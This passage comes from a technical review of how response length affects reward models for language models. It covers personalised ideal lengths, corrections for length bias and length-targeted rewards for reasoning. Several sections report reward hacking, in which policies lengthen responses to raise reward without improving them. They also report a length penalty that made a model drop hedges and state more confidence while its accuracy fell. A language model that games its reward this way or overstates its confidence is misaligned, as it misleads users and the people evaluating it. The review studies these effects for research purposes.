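Chen and colleagues make a good case that the data are responsible for this result. The annotators followed a rubric, and the researchers who collected the summary data kept only annotators who agreed with them often enough. In a large dataset of preferences between AI-generated images, people who judged the same pair disagreed on only 701 of 12,487 pairs. A process that removes disagreement leaves nothing for a personalised model to learn. But the result is equally consistent with people not differing much in what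 they want from a summary, and only data collected without a rubric could show which explanation is right.

Two further tests confirm that PAL finds groups when they exist. To add disagreement to the image data, the team tinted some images and assumed that half the people like red tones and half like blue. PAL then predicted 95.2% of choices, compared with 75.4% for a model with one reward for everyone. In a simulation where 100 people belonged to three groups with real ideal points, accuracy rose from 72% with one prototype to 84% with two and 91% with three.

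PAL also can't represent an ideal length outside the range of its prototypes, because it models each person's ideal as a weighted average of them. With prototypes at 100 and 800 words, it would place someone who wants 50 words at 100 and someone who wants 1,600 at 800. The people with the most unusual tastes would therefore get the least accurate rewards.

### Low-rank personal reward models

Other personal reward models share structure between people without assuming ideal points. In a typical low-rank model, all people share a few reward functions φ₁ to φ<sub>K</sub>, and each person has their own weights on them:

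$$r_i(x,c)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_{ik}\,\varphi_k(x,c).$$

A table of everyone's scores for every response is "low-rank" if only *K* numbers per person and *K* per response determine it, however large the table is. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* applies this idea to the parameters of the reward models instead of their outputs. The method learns all the personal models jointly from limited data on each person, without assuming that the models share one representation of the responses.

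The shared functions determine whether such a model can express an ideal length. If only one of them involves length, and it rises steadily as responses get longer, people can differ in how much they like long responses, but nobody can have an ideal length between the shortest and the longest. If the functions include both length, *x*, and its square, *x*², each person can have their own ideal length.

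For quadratic rewards with equal γ, averaging the rewards is equivalent to averaging the ideal points. If one shared reward peaks at 100 words and another at 800, a person who weights them 0.7 and 0.3 has a combined reward that peaks at 187 words, as in PAL. The combined reward differs from PAL's only by a constant, which cancels in every comparison. With narrow bell-shaped rewards, averaging the ideal points still gives one peak between the prototypes, but averaging the rewards gives two peaks, one near each prototype. Two peaks might suit someone who likes either a quick answer or a full treatment but nothing in between.

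A low-rank model is therefore more flexible and can include ideal points as a special case. PAL builds in the peak, so it should need less data if people do have ideal points in the learned space. There is little direct evidence yet on whether flexibility or data efficiency matters more with real preferences.

### What real ratings reveal about individuals

The best evidence on how much people differ over length comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Each participant opened several conversations and rated the answers that up to four language models gave to each opening prompt, on a scale from 1 to 100. Zihan Chen and colleagues (not the Chen team behind PAL) analysed these ratings for the 1,396 people and 29,347 responses mentioned earlier. They compared responses only when the same person had rated them for the same prompt.

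The effect of response length averaged 5.56 rating points per standard deviation, but it varied with the prompt. It was 1.38 points larger for each additional standard deviation of prompt length, and 1.68 points larger in conversations about controversial topics. This fits the idea that longer or more difficult prompts have a higher ideal response length, although it could also mean that people care more about response length for those prompts.

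The analysis can't locate an ideal length because it includes length only as a linear term in log word count, which has no peak. The median length is only 57 words and length is capped, so the slope would be positive whether nearly everyone wanted 150 words or as many as possible.

In written feedback, at least 7% of participants asked for shorter responses at some point and 24% asked for longer ones. These figures are undercounts, as an independent check suggests the coding rules found only about a fifth of the requests. Some people evidently found even these short responses too long, so a single monotone reward for length is wrong for them. But a request for a shorter response may come from someone who got one of the longest ones, or who disliked the padding.

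People showed substantial, stable differences in how they weighted length. In units of each person's own rating spread, the average weight was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people have a negative weight and prefer shorter responses even in this range.

With a median of six conversations per participant, the data were too sparse to estimate any particular person's weight reliably. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates correlated at an average of only 0.02 across features. Their simulations show that a correlation about this low is expected even if people differ as much as the model estimates. For length, the expected correlation was 0.044. A rough extrapolation from that figure, using the standard formula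 for how reliability grows with more data, suggests that a person would need about 60 such conversations before half the variation in the estimates reflected real differences.

Knowing the person also barely helped to predict choices. A model that treated everyone alike put 65.8% of held-out pairs in the right order. The most useful kind of personal information, written feedback from the person's other conversations, raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Weights estimated from the person's own ratings lowered it by 0.02 points. A better model with no personal information raised it by 1.11 points. About 0.35 points of that gain came from training on pairs instead of ratings, and the rest came from allowing nonlinear effects and interactions. A curved effect of length may explain some of the gain from nonlinear effects and interactions, but the comparison doesn't isolate it.

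Chen and colleagues also cite a follow-up study that re-recruited 530 of the participants two years later and found only marginal gains from tuning a language model to each person's preferences.

### Personal ideals from a few conversations

These results suggest that personal ideal lengths are hard to estimate from ordinary use. If everyone shares the same γ, a person's slope for length is proportional to the distance between their ideal and the lengths they saw. Their ideal is then about as hard to estimate as the slope, and allowing γ to vary between people makes the ideal harder to estimate.

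The small gain in prediction from knowing personal ideals is weak evidence that they don't matter. Knowing someone's ideal changes the predicted choice only for pairs whose midpoint lies between that person's ideal and the average ideal. Suppose people's ideals range from 150 to 600 words. If nearly every pair has a midpoint below 100 words, all of these people prefer the longer response in those pairs, and knowing their exact ideals would hardly improve the predictions. But the differences between their ideals would matter a great deal once a language model writes responses of 150 to 600 words, as many now do.

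Better-chosen comparisons would also provide much more information than PRISM's conversations, in which the responses differed in many ways besides length. Suppose a person compares pairs of responses that are equally good apart from length and differ by one doubling in length, with midpoints near the person's ideal. If γ is known to be 0.5, *n* comparisons give the ideal with a standard error of about 2/√*n* doublings. After six comparisons, the standard error is 0.8 doublings, so an estimate of 200 words has a one-standard-error range of roughly 115 to 350 words. After 100 comparisons, the range is 174 to 230. Using pairs two doublings apart halves the standard error as long as the midpoint stays close to the ideal.

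With so little data, the developer should pull each person's estimate towards the average. Suppose ideals vary between people with a standard deviation of one doubling around 400 words, and six comparisons suggest that someone's ideal is 100. The person's own data then get a weight of about 0.6, so the combined estimate is 1.2 doublings below 400, or about 174 words. For a person with no history, the estimate is 400. This is safer than using the person's data alone, which could give an estimate several times too long or too short, and the combined estimate improves as judgements accumulate.

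In the PRISM analysis, people's requests about length in earlier conversations predicted how they would weight length later, but their rankings of abstract priorities such as factuality and creativity didn't. The estimated difference between someone who asked for shorter responses in every other conversation and someone who never asked about length was about 6 rating points, enough to cancel the average preference for longer responses. Few people ask that often, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests that asking someone directly about length could be more informative than dozens of ratings.

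*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can follow a written profile of a user's values and four style preferences. One of these preferences is length, which is either "verbose" or "concise". Like a More/Less setting for tone, this gives a direction but no stopping point, so it can't describe someone who wants about 200 words.

Even with such simple profiles, the best models picked the right response less than 75% of the time when given the full profile, but over 99% of the time when given only the parts relevant to the comparison. The second figure is so high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which a strong model, GPT-4.1, chose correctly from the relevant information alone. The gap still suggests that reward models have trouble finding one preference among some 200 statements about a person. Without any profile, they tended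 to favour verbose and confident responses.

A developer who stores a preferred length can avoid that difficulty by putting the number directly into the reward as *v<sub>i</sub>* instead of in the text. A request for something shorter then lowers *v<sub>i</sub>*, and a request for more detail raises it.

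## Removing the effect of length from a reward model

Many developers who worry about length try to remove its effect on the reward model instead of estimating an ideal length. They treat length as a nuisance that raises scores without improving the responses. This problem is usually called length bias, which means that a reward model prefers longer responses more than their quality warrants. Measuring the bias requires a judgment about how much of that preference is warranted, and most corrections assume that none of it is.

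### How much of the reward was length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train language models on three tasks, and responses got longer on all of them. To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they sorted the responses by length into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On question answering, only 2% of the gain arose within bands. The rest came from a shift to longer responses, which the reward model scored higher.

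They then replaced the learned reward with a formula that depends only on length and peaks at a target length above the starting model's average. Language models standing in for human annotators compared the resulting responses with the starting model's.

| Task | Tokens before training | Tokens after training | Share of reward gain within length bands | Win rate, learned reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
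|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Conversation | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |
| Technical questions | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The annotators' preference for longer responses can't fully explain this. Picking the longest of eight responses from the starting model won only 48% of question-answering comparisons, although those responses were longer (141 tokens) than the ones from length-only training (118).

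The result shows that, apart from length, these reward models had learned little that training could use. The extra length may still have been useful. The starting responses were short, and if people's ideal length was well above 100 tokens, a reward that pushed responses towards it would have helped. Singhal and colleagues accept that optimising length may be legitimate, because longer responses can be more informative.

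Even a slight preference for longer responses in the data can be enough to make reward correlate with length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that chosen responses were only slightly longer on average than rejected ones. The datasets that Singhal and colleagues used also only slightly favored longer responses, yet the correlation between reward and length was between 0.55 and 0.72.

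One remedy is to balance the data so that the longer response wins as often as it loses. On question answering, this lowered the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On conversation, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing also discards evidence if people really prefer the longer of two short responses.

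### Subtracting a straight line

The simplest correction to the reward itself is a length penalty,

$$r'(y)=r(y)-\alpha L(y),$$

where *L*(*y*) is the length of response *y* and α is a constant that the developer chooses. Singhal and colleagues tried a version scaled to the spread of the rewards. On two of the three tasks, the reward then failed to rise during training. On conversation, responses shrank from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of comparisons with responses from ordinary training.

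Another approach is to separate length from quality inside the reward model. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, treat length as a confounder, something that influences the judgements without being part of what people truly want. Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality (*r*<sup>Q</sup>) and one for length (*r*<sup>L</sup>). Their sum has to predict people's choices through the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty. Training adds a second penalty,

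$$\left|\rho(r^Q,L)\right|-\rho(r^L,L),$$

where ρ is the correlation across a batch of responses. It is lowest when the quality head has no correlation with length and the length head has a perfect one. The developer then discards the length head and trains the language model on *r*<sup>Q</sup> alone.

To compare methods fairly, the ODIN paper plots each trained model's win score against its average response length and identifies the highest score at each length. A length penalty improved this trade-off, and ODIN improved it more.

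Both methods use a straight line to correct for length, so if people have an ideal length, the correction can move the reward's peak away from it. Suppose the responses in the data have 50, 100 and 200 words and the ideal is 200. With the quadratic reward from the earlier examples, the true scores are 0, 1.5 and 2, so the best-fitting line rises by 1 per doubling. Subtracting it leaves 0, 0.5 and 0. The corrected reward has no correlation with length, but it peaks at 100 words instead of 200.

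This is not a quirk of the numbers. For a quadratic reward that peaks at *p*, when the lengths are spread symmetrically around a mean *m*,

$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,x)=2\gamma\,(p-m)\operatorname{Var}(x),$$

which is zero only if *p* = *m*. Removing the correlation therefore moves the peak to the average length in the data, wherever people's ideal was. A reward model trained on many kinds of prompt has more freedom than this, because the correlation only has to vanish across the whole batch. Still, a later comparison by the developers of FiMi-RM found that, in best-of-N selection, ODIN mainly shifted choices towards medium-length responses instead of short ones, which is what the formula would predict.

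If the true reward peaks at some length and the bias adds a linear term, subtracting exactly that term restores the peak. But a regression of scores on length measures the bias and the real preference for length together.

Linear corrections are still in use. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) combines balanced sampling with a linear length term in the reward model's training penalty.

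### Controlling for length in evaluation

Researchers also correct for length when they evaluate language models. In AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, a language model such as GPT-4 compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Developers could raise their model's win rate just by making its responses longer, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a win rate corrected for length.

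*RainbowPO* (2024) explains how the length-controlled win rate is calculated. A logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two responses. Setting the length difference to zero then gives the win rate the model would supposedly have had at the baseline's length. Suppose the log-odds of winning are 0.2 plus 0.003 for each extra word. A model that writes 200 words more than the baseline wins 69% of the time, but its length-controlled win rate is σ(0.2), or 55%.

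The correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the AI judge valued length more than the voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters were indifferent to length.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short responses from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. If a model always writes more than the baseline, its length-controlled win rate is an extrapolation, which may be wrong if the fitted slope doesn't hold outside the data. Another weakness is that the regression uses only the difference in length. By the midpoint identity, 100 extra words can help a short response and harm a long one, but the regression fits a single coefficient to both cases.

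### Subtracting a curve

In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) correct the scores without changing the reward model or assuming that score varies linearly with length. They collect many scored responses and estimate the typical score at each length by local regression. For a 300-word response, this means fitting a line to responses of similar length, weighting the closest most heavily, and taking the line's value at 300 words. The calibrated score is the original score minus this typical score.

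Suppose a 300-word response scores 2.4 and a 120-word response scores 1.5. If typical scores at those lengths are 1.8 and 0.7, subtracting them gives calibrated scores of 0.6 and 0.8, so the shorter response ranks higher. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 33 reward models with the RewardBench benchmark. The largest gain, 3.11 points on average, came from applying a fixed length penalty first and local regression second. Four models did worse, by about one point at most. The average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02, whereas the penalty alone reduced it only to 0.21.

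The combination that did best on RewardBench did worse than local regression alone on another test, in which Huang and colleagues measured how much a language model's win rate changes when it is told to be detailed or concise. With one reward model as the judge, this measure was 25.6% for the combination and 9.0% for local regression alone. Training language models with scores calibrated by local regression, instead of the original scores, raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama 3 8B and 7 points for Gemma 2 9B.

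The method makes the strong assumption that responses of any two lengths are, on average, equally good. In the example with true scores of 0, 1.5 and 2, local regression would subtract exactly those values and leave three zeros. A flexible curve therefore erases a real peak, which a straight line would misplace. After this correction, the calibrated reward gives the 50-word and 200-word responses equal scores, even though people prefer the 200-word one 88% of the time.

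### FiMi-RM

FiMi-RM, which Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) present in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, builds a flexible correction into the reward model's training. It has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, length bias included.
2. Train a small network that sees only the number of tokens in a response, so that its output correlates as strongly as possible with the reward model's score.
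3. Train the two in turn, switching every eight steps. The reward model learns to predict people's choices while reducing its correlation with the small network's output, and the small network then refits its curve to the changed scores.

The alternation matters because a reward model could otherwise escape a fixed curve by depending on length in some new way.

Zhao and colleagues trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, starting from two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They measured accuracy separately on test pairs where people had chosen the longer response (58% of the total) and pairs where people had chosen the shorter one.

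| Reward model | Qwen, longer chosen | Qwen, shorter chosen | Gemma, longer chosen | Gemma, shorter chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM brings the two accuracies much closer together with little change in total accuracy, which fell from 70.1% to 69.8% for Qwen and rose from 66.4% to 67.3% for Gemma.

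Equal accuracy on the two groups is a questionable goal, though. If the responses in each pair differ only in length and 58% of people prefer the longer one, the most accurate model always predicts "longer". It is right on every pair where the longer response won and wrong on all the others. A gap between the two accuracies can therefore reflect a real preference as well as a bias.

The results after selection and training are more persuasive. Zhao and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-N selection with N = 8, and to label comparisons for DPO. GPT-4 then compared the responses with those of the starting model. These are the length-controlled win rates:

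| Reward model | Best-of-8, Qwen | Best-of-8, Gemma | DPO, Qwen | DPO, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.3% | 62.9% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 69.2% | 62.7% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| ODIN | 71.4% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 58.0% |
| FiMi-RM | 72.6% | 66.7% | 62.2% | 59.5% |

A length-controlled win rate can't show whether the new length suits people better, because it sets the effect of length to zero. But the uncorrected win rates rose too. For Qwen with DPO, the rate rose from 61.7% to 67.3% while the average response shrank from 254 tokens to 174. Since GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses, this is good evidence that training with the ordinary reward model had made responses too long.

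### What the fitted curve describes

The small network's curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens, and in some cases dips slightly for longer responses. This looks like the rising half of a single-peaked preference and the start of its peak, which might suggest an ideal length.

However, the curve describes the reward model. It gives the typical score at each length across many prompts, and the Bradley-Terry model doesn't determine how scores compare between prompts. Suppose responses to a factual question score 2 at 50 words and 3 at 100, and responses to a request for an essay score 0 at 400 words and 1 at 800. The pooled curve falls sharply between 100 and 400 words, although the longer response scores higher for both prompts. Adding 5 to both essay scores changes none of the predicted choices, but the pooled curve then rises from 50 to 800 words.

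Even a curve for a single prompt would include the reward model's estimates at lengths that few comparisons covered, so only people's choices at lengths on both sides of the bend can show whether their preference starts to fall there. The curve is useful for showing which lengths the reward model will push a language model toward during training.

Zhao and colleagues leave open whether people's preferences are independent of length. They note that people often prefer detailed responses and that some prompts explicitly ask for length.

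### Corrections that go too far

Removing the entire effect of length makes the reward worse if some of that effect is legitimate. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in recent reward models. For each school mathematics question in a set, they paired an incorrect answer (184 words on average) with a correct one that was either concise (171 words) or padded (477 words). A reward model that scores only correctness should pick the correct answer equally often whether it is concise or padded.

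An older reward model based on DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when that answer was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbosity, were more likely to prefer a wrong answer when the correct one was padded. Marking down a padded answer is reasonable, since most people would probably rather read the shorter one, but the penalty should not be large enough to outweigh correctness.

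Some methods try to preserve the legitimate effects of length. Fein and colleagues report that Yuyan Bu and colleagues had already seen existing corrections overcorrect. In 2025, Bu and colleagues proposed ALBM. According to Zhao and colleagues, it adds a prompt analyser that reweights the reward for each prompt. For instance, a correction like this could subtract a point for every 100 words in the answer to a factual question but subtract nothing for length in a cover letter.

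This clearly improves on a single correction for all prompts, but a weight only strengthens or weakens the effect of length. Unless the length score itself peaks at some length, the reward still has no ideal length for a given prompt.

Response-conditioned modelling, a method published at ICLR 2026, deals with prompts that state a length. In addition to the usual comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, it compares the same response under two different prompts. For example, a 150-word response should score higher under "explain this in under 200 words" than under "explain this in under 100 words". Because the text is identical, neither its length nor its quality can account for the difference, and the reward model has to learn what the instruction means. The method therefore reduces length bias without making the reward model ignore requests about length. It helps less with the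 many prompts that imply a suitable length but don't state one.

### When the bias moves elsewhere

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that a correction can look successful in the data and still fail once a developer uses the reward. They applied Huang and colleagues' local regression to five reward models and had each model pick the best of 64 responses to AlpacaEval prompts. The correlation between score and length, pooled over all prompts, fell from 0.316 to 0.037 on average. Because best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, they also computed the correlation within each prompt.

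| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After local regression | After removing a length direction | Length-controlled win rate after local regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% |

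(The win rates compare the selected responses with those that the same reward model selected before the correction.)

All four newer models ended up with a negative correlation, and in three of them it was larger in magnitude than the original. On mathematics questions, the same correction left all four with a larger positive correlation than before.

Subtracting the pooled slope can overcorrect for length because that slope mixes differences between prompts with differences within them. Suppose each doubling of length adds 0.2 to the score for any given prompt, but the pooled slope is 0.6 because prompts that draw long responses also have higher scores. Subtracting 0.6 per doubling makes the pooled slope zero, but within each prompt, every doubling now lowers the score by 0.4, so the corrected reward favors short responses.

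The damage in this experiment was small, with win rates between 48.2% and 51.2%. Two of the five were significantly below 50%, and two were significantly above. Lamparth and colleagues also used only one setting of the calibration, which they did not tune. Fein and colleagues developed the alternative in the table, which finds the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long responses from short ones and removes it. It brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models and improved the win rate for four. The two teams share members, so an independent comparison would be useful.

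A within-prompt correlation of zero between reward and length isn't necessarily right either. If the ideal length for a prompt is 200 words and all the candidate responses have between 300 and 600, a good reward should have a strong negative correlation with length.

In a second experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a linear length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. But accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence in its answers rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change trivia accuracy or confidence, so the penalty was responsible.

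Their explanation is that hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages phrases like "I'm not entirely sure", and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. They didn't test directly whether the reward for confidence drove the change, and the experiment used one language model and one reward model. With four training runs per setting, the 95% interval for the lower trivia accuracy is wide (29% to 52%), though the fall is statistically significant.

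A formula from the same study shows why the side effects are hard to foresee. In a simplified model with linear rewards and normally distributed attributes, removing a reward of 1 per unit of length changes the average level of another attribute *z* by

$$\Delta z=-\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},z)}{\beta},$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the covariance is taken over the starting model's own responses. If that model's longer responses are also its more accurate ones, pushing length down pulls accuracy down too. For another starting model, the same correction could raise accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues use this to prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can reliably separate a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every response is known. Of the 30 published corrections they surveyed, none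 came with the measurements needed to tell.

### Checking a correction

Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning both compare responses to the same prompt, so a developer who removes the effect of length should compute the correlation between score and length within prompts, before and after the correction. The correlation between people's judgements of those responses and length is a better benchmark than zero.

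The developer should also look at each length range separately. In the running example, scores of 0, 1.5, 2, 1.5 and 0 at 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 words have no overall correlation with length, although length strongly affects them. The slope averages 1 per doubling up to 200 words and −1 per doubling after that. If people's choices show the same two slopes, there is nothing to remove. If people's liking keeps rising up to 400 words, the reward model's scores start falling too early, and a correction that only targets the overall correlation would not fix this.

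Finally, the developer should run best-of-N selection or a short round of reinforcement learning with both the original and the corrected reward, and compare the resulting responses. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence, flattery and correctness, and repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family. If quality falls, they suggest trying fractions of the correction, such as a quarter, a half and three quarters. If some fraction improves on the original reward, the full correction was too large. If none does, the correction is probably removing something that people value in longer responses.

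## Rewarding closeness to a target length

A developer who knows roughly what length is ideal can build it into the training reward instead of removing the effect of length. The total reward then has a quality part, such as a reward model's score or one point for a correct answer, and a length part. The length part usually has one of four shapes. In the table, *L* is the response's length, and α and β set how steep the reward is.

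| Shape | Length reward | Slope on the short side | Slope on the long side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target *T* | −α × distance from *T* | +α | −α |
| Cap *C* | 0 up to *C*, then −α(*L* − *C*) | 0 | −α |
| Band from *A* to *B* | 0 inside, −α × distance from the nearer edge outside | +α below *A* | −α above *B* |
| Levelling off after *S* | β(*L* − *S*) up to *S*, then ln(1 + *L* − *S*) | β | 1/(1 + *L* − *S*) |

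The last shape is still monotone, because its slope shrinks but never reaches zero. With *L* in hundreds of words and *S* = 2, a 400-word response gets ln 3 = 1.10 and an 800-word one gets ln 7 = 1.95, so best-of-N selection on this reward alone picks the longest response. A cap is monotone in the other direction, since it never gives a longer response a higher reward than a shorter one. Only the target and the band penalise both responses that are too short and responses that are too long.

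A reward that levels off can still peak when combined with a constant penalty per word, as in the opening example about the sky. A cap also produces a peak if the quality part of the reward rises with length.

### How steep the length reward must be

Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 to the score for each extra word, useful or not, and the developer sets a target of 200 words. With a linear penalty of α = 0.001 per word of distance from the target, the total reward still rises by 0.001 for each word beyond 200, so training keeps lengthening the responses. With α = 0.003, the total reward peaks at exactly 200 words. A quadratic penalty of 0.00001 times the squared distance moves the peak to 300 words, where the penalty lowers the total by 0.002 per extra word and cancels the reward model's increase. When the reward model adds a constant amount per word, a quadratic penalty always limits the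 length, but the peak is above the target.

A length-biased reward model also pulls responses toward the upper edge of a target band. If the band runs from 100 to 400 words and the penalty for leaving it is steep enough, responses end up at 400 words. The lower edge then has no effect, and the band acts only as a cap.

A small penalty can also have a large effect. Most work on reasoning length uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the language model writes a group of responses to each prompt and training encourages those that score above the group's average. GRPO usually divides each response's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight responses to an easy question are correct and their length penalties range from 0 to 0.02, their rewards differ only because of those penalties. After the division, the penalties count for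 about as much as the difference between right and wrong does on a hard question.

### Targets and caps for reasoning

The best-measured length optimum is for the working that reasoning models write out before they answer. Developers can check the answers to mathematics problems automatically.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason for a requested number of tokens. They added "Think for *N* tokens" to each problem, with *N* drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and used the reward

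$$r=\mathbb 1[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,\lvert N-L\rvert .$$

The reward for a correct answer equals the penalty for missing the target length by 3,333 tokens. Because neither the target nor the response could exceed about 4,000 tokens, a correct answer nearly always outscored a wrong one.

On mathematics problems, the average length was within about 3% of the requested length. This figure understates the typical error, because responses that are too long cancel out those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, in which they don't cancel, was 18%, and 10% after further training. On general-knowledge questions, even the average was off by about 40%, mostly when the requested length was much longer than the questions needed.

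The penalty depends on the distance in tokens, so a response that misses by 300 tokens loses 0.09 whether the request was for 100 tokens or 4,000. If people perceive length in doublings, the miss is far worse for the 100-token request. A developer who wants the penalty to reflect this can measure the distance in doublings instead.

After 700 steps with this reward, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version for 120 steps with a maximum instead of an exact target:

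$$r=\mathbb 1[\text{correct}]\times\operatorname{clip}\big(\alpha(N-L)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big).$$

The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 at the limit, 1 if it is at least 1,667 tokens under it, and 0 if it is at least that far over. Unlike a plain cap, this reward continues to favour shorter correct answers well below the limit. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, whereas under the first reward a wrong answer scores higher if it is the target length.

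The maximum-length version matched the accuracy of the same model trained without length control. The exact-length version was about 1% less accurate, probably because it spent as many tokens on easy problems as on hard ones. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a much larger system in the same order, for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward and then about 100 with the maximum-length reward. The first stage teaches the model to control its length, and the second lets it use fewer tokens.

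Training runs often need a cap on response length for engineering reasons. A response cut off at the cap has no final answer, so it normally counts as a failure. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can punish sound reasoning for being long. When the researchers left cut-off responses out of the training updates, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 30% to 36%. They later added a soft cap, a reward term that is 0 up to 16,384 tokens and then falls linearly to −1 at 20,480. The slope there is −1/4,096 (about −0.00024) per token, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5.

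The soft cap raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%, a gain of about one problem out of 30. Yu and colleagues added their techniques one after another, so the gain might have been different in another order. They chose 16,384 tokens to limit the compute spent on longer responses, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it is an ideal length.

### Levelling off, or stopping at a threshold

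*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) applies the levelling-off shape to reward scores instead of length. The idea comes from economics, where each further unit of a good usually adds less satisfaction. Once a response is safe enough, making it safer should add little reward, while a dangerous response should lose a lot.

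In their main experiment, they doubled harmlessness scores below a threshold of 0 and replaced each score *r* above it with ln(1 + *r*). A small increase in the original score therefore adds twice that amount to the new score below the threshold, about the same amount just above it and a quarter as much at a score of 3. They then added an unchanged helpfulness score and trained a 2-billion-parameter language model on the sum. Excluding ties, a larger model acting as judge preferred this model's responses to those of an ordinarily trained model in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons.

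The levelling off seems to have contributed little to this. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues made the reward linear above the threshold, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. When they instead removed the extra penalty below the threshold, helpfulness fell sharply because the model often avoided answering. The transformation never changes which of two responses has the higher harmlessness score. It can affect a choice only by changing how much harmlessness counts relative to something else, so it can't by itself give an attribute an optimum.

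Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, go further and stop rewarding increases in a component once those increases do harm. They used two rewards to train GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. As training raised either reward, a separate evaluation score rose until what they call the proxy point, then fell.

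The proxy points for the two rewards together differed from those for each reward alone because the rewards are correlated. Tuning length and warmth separately is therefore risky, since warm responses are often longer.

Moskovitz and colleagues then used the proxy points as constraints. One version keeps the language model as close as possible to the initial model while requiring each average reward to equal its proxy point. The algorithm learns the weight on each reward during training, raising it while the average is below the proxy point and lowering it while the average is above, so the developer doesn't need to guess α. In the earlier example, the weight on length would keep growing until it outweighed the reward model's 0.002 per word.

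The constraint applies to the average length, not to each response. Responses can average 200 words if each has 200, if factual questions get 50 and advice gets 350, or if lengths vary at random, regardless of what the question needs. The method also needs a trustworthy evaluation to find the proxy points, and Moskovitz and colleagues used automatic measures of text quality and diversity instead of human judgments. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reuses the approach with a single learned reward model. It repeats the search several times and takes the most conservative proxy point, which is sensible when the turning point varies between runs.

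### Does accuracy peak at some reasoning length?

A target for reasoning length only makes sense if longer reasoning eventually stops helping. Several studies have found an inverted U, where accuracy rises with reasoning length and then falls. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model to reason about whether a document supports a claim. They sorted about 29,300 test cases into ten equal groups by reasoning length, and accuracy was highest in the middle groups. The model accepted claims too readily after very short reasoning and rejected too many after very long reasoning.

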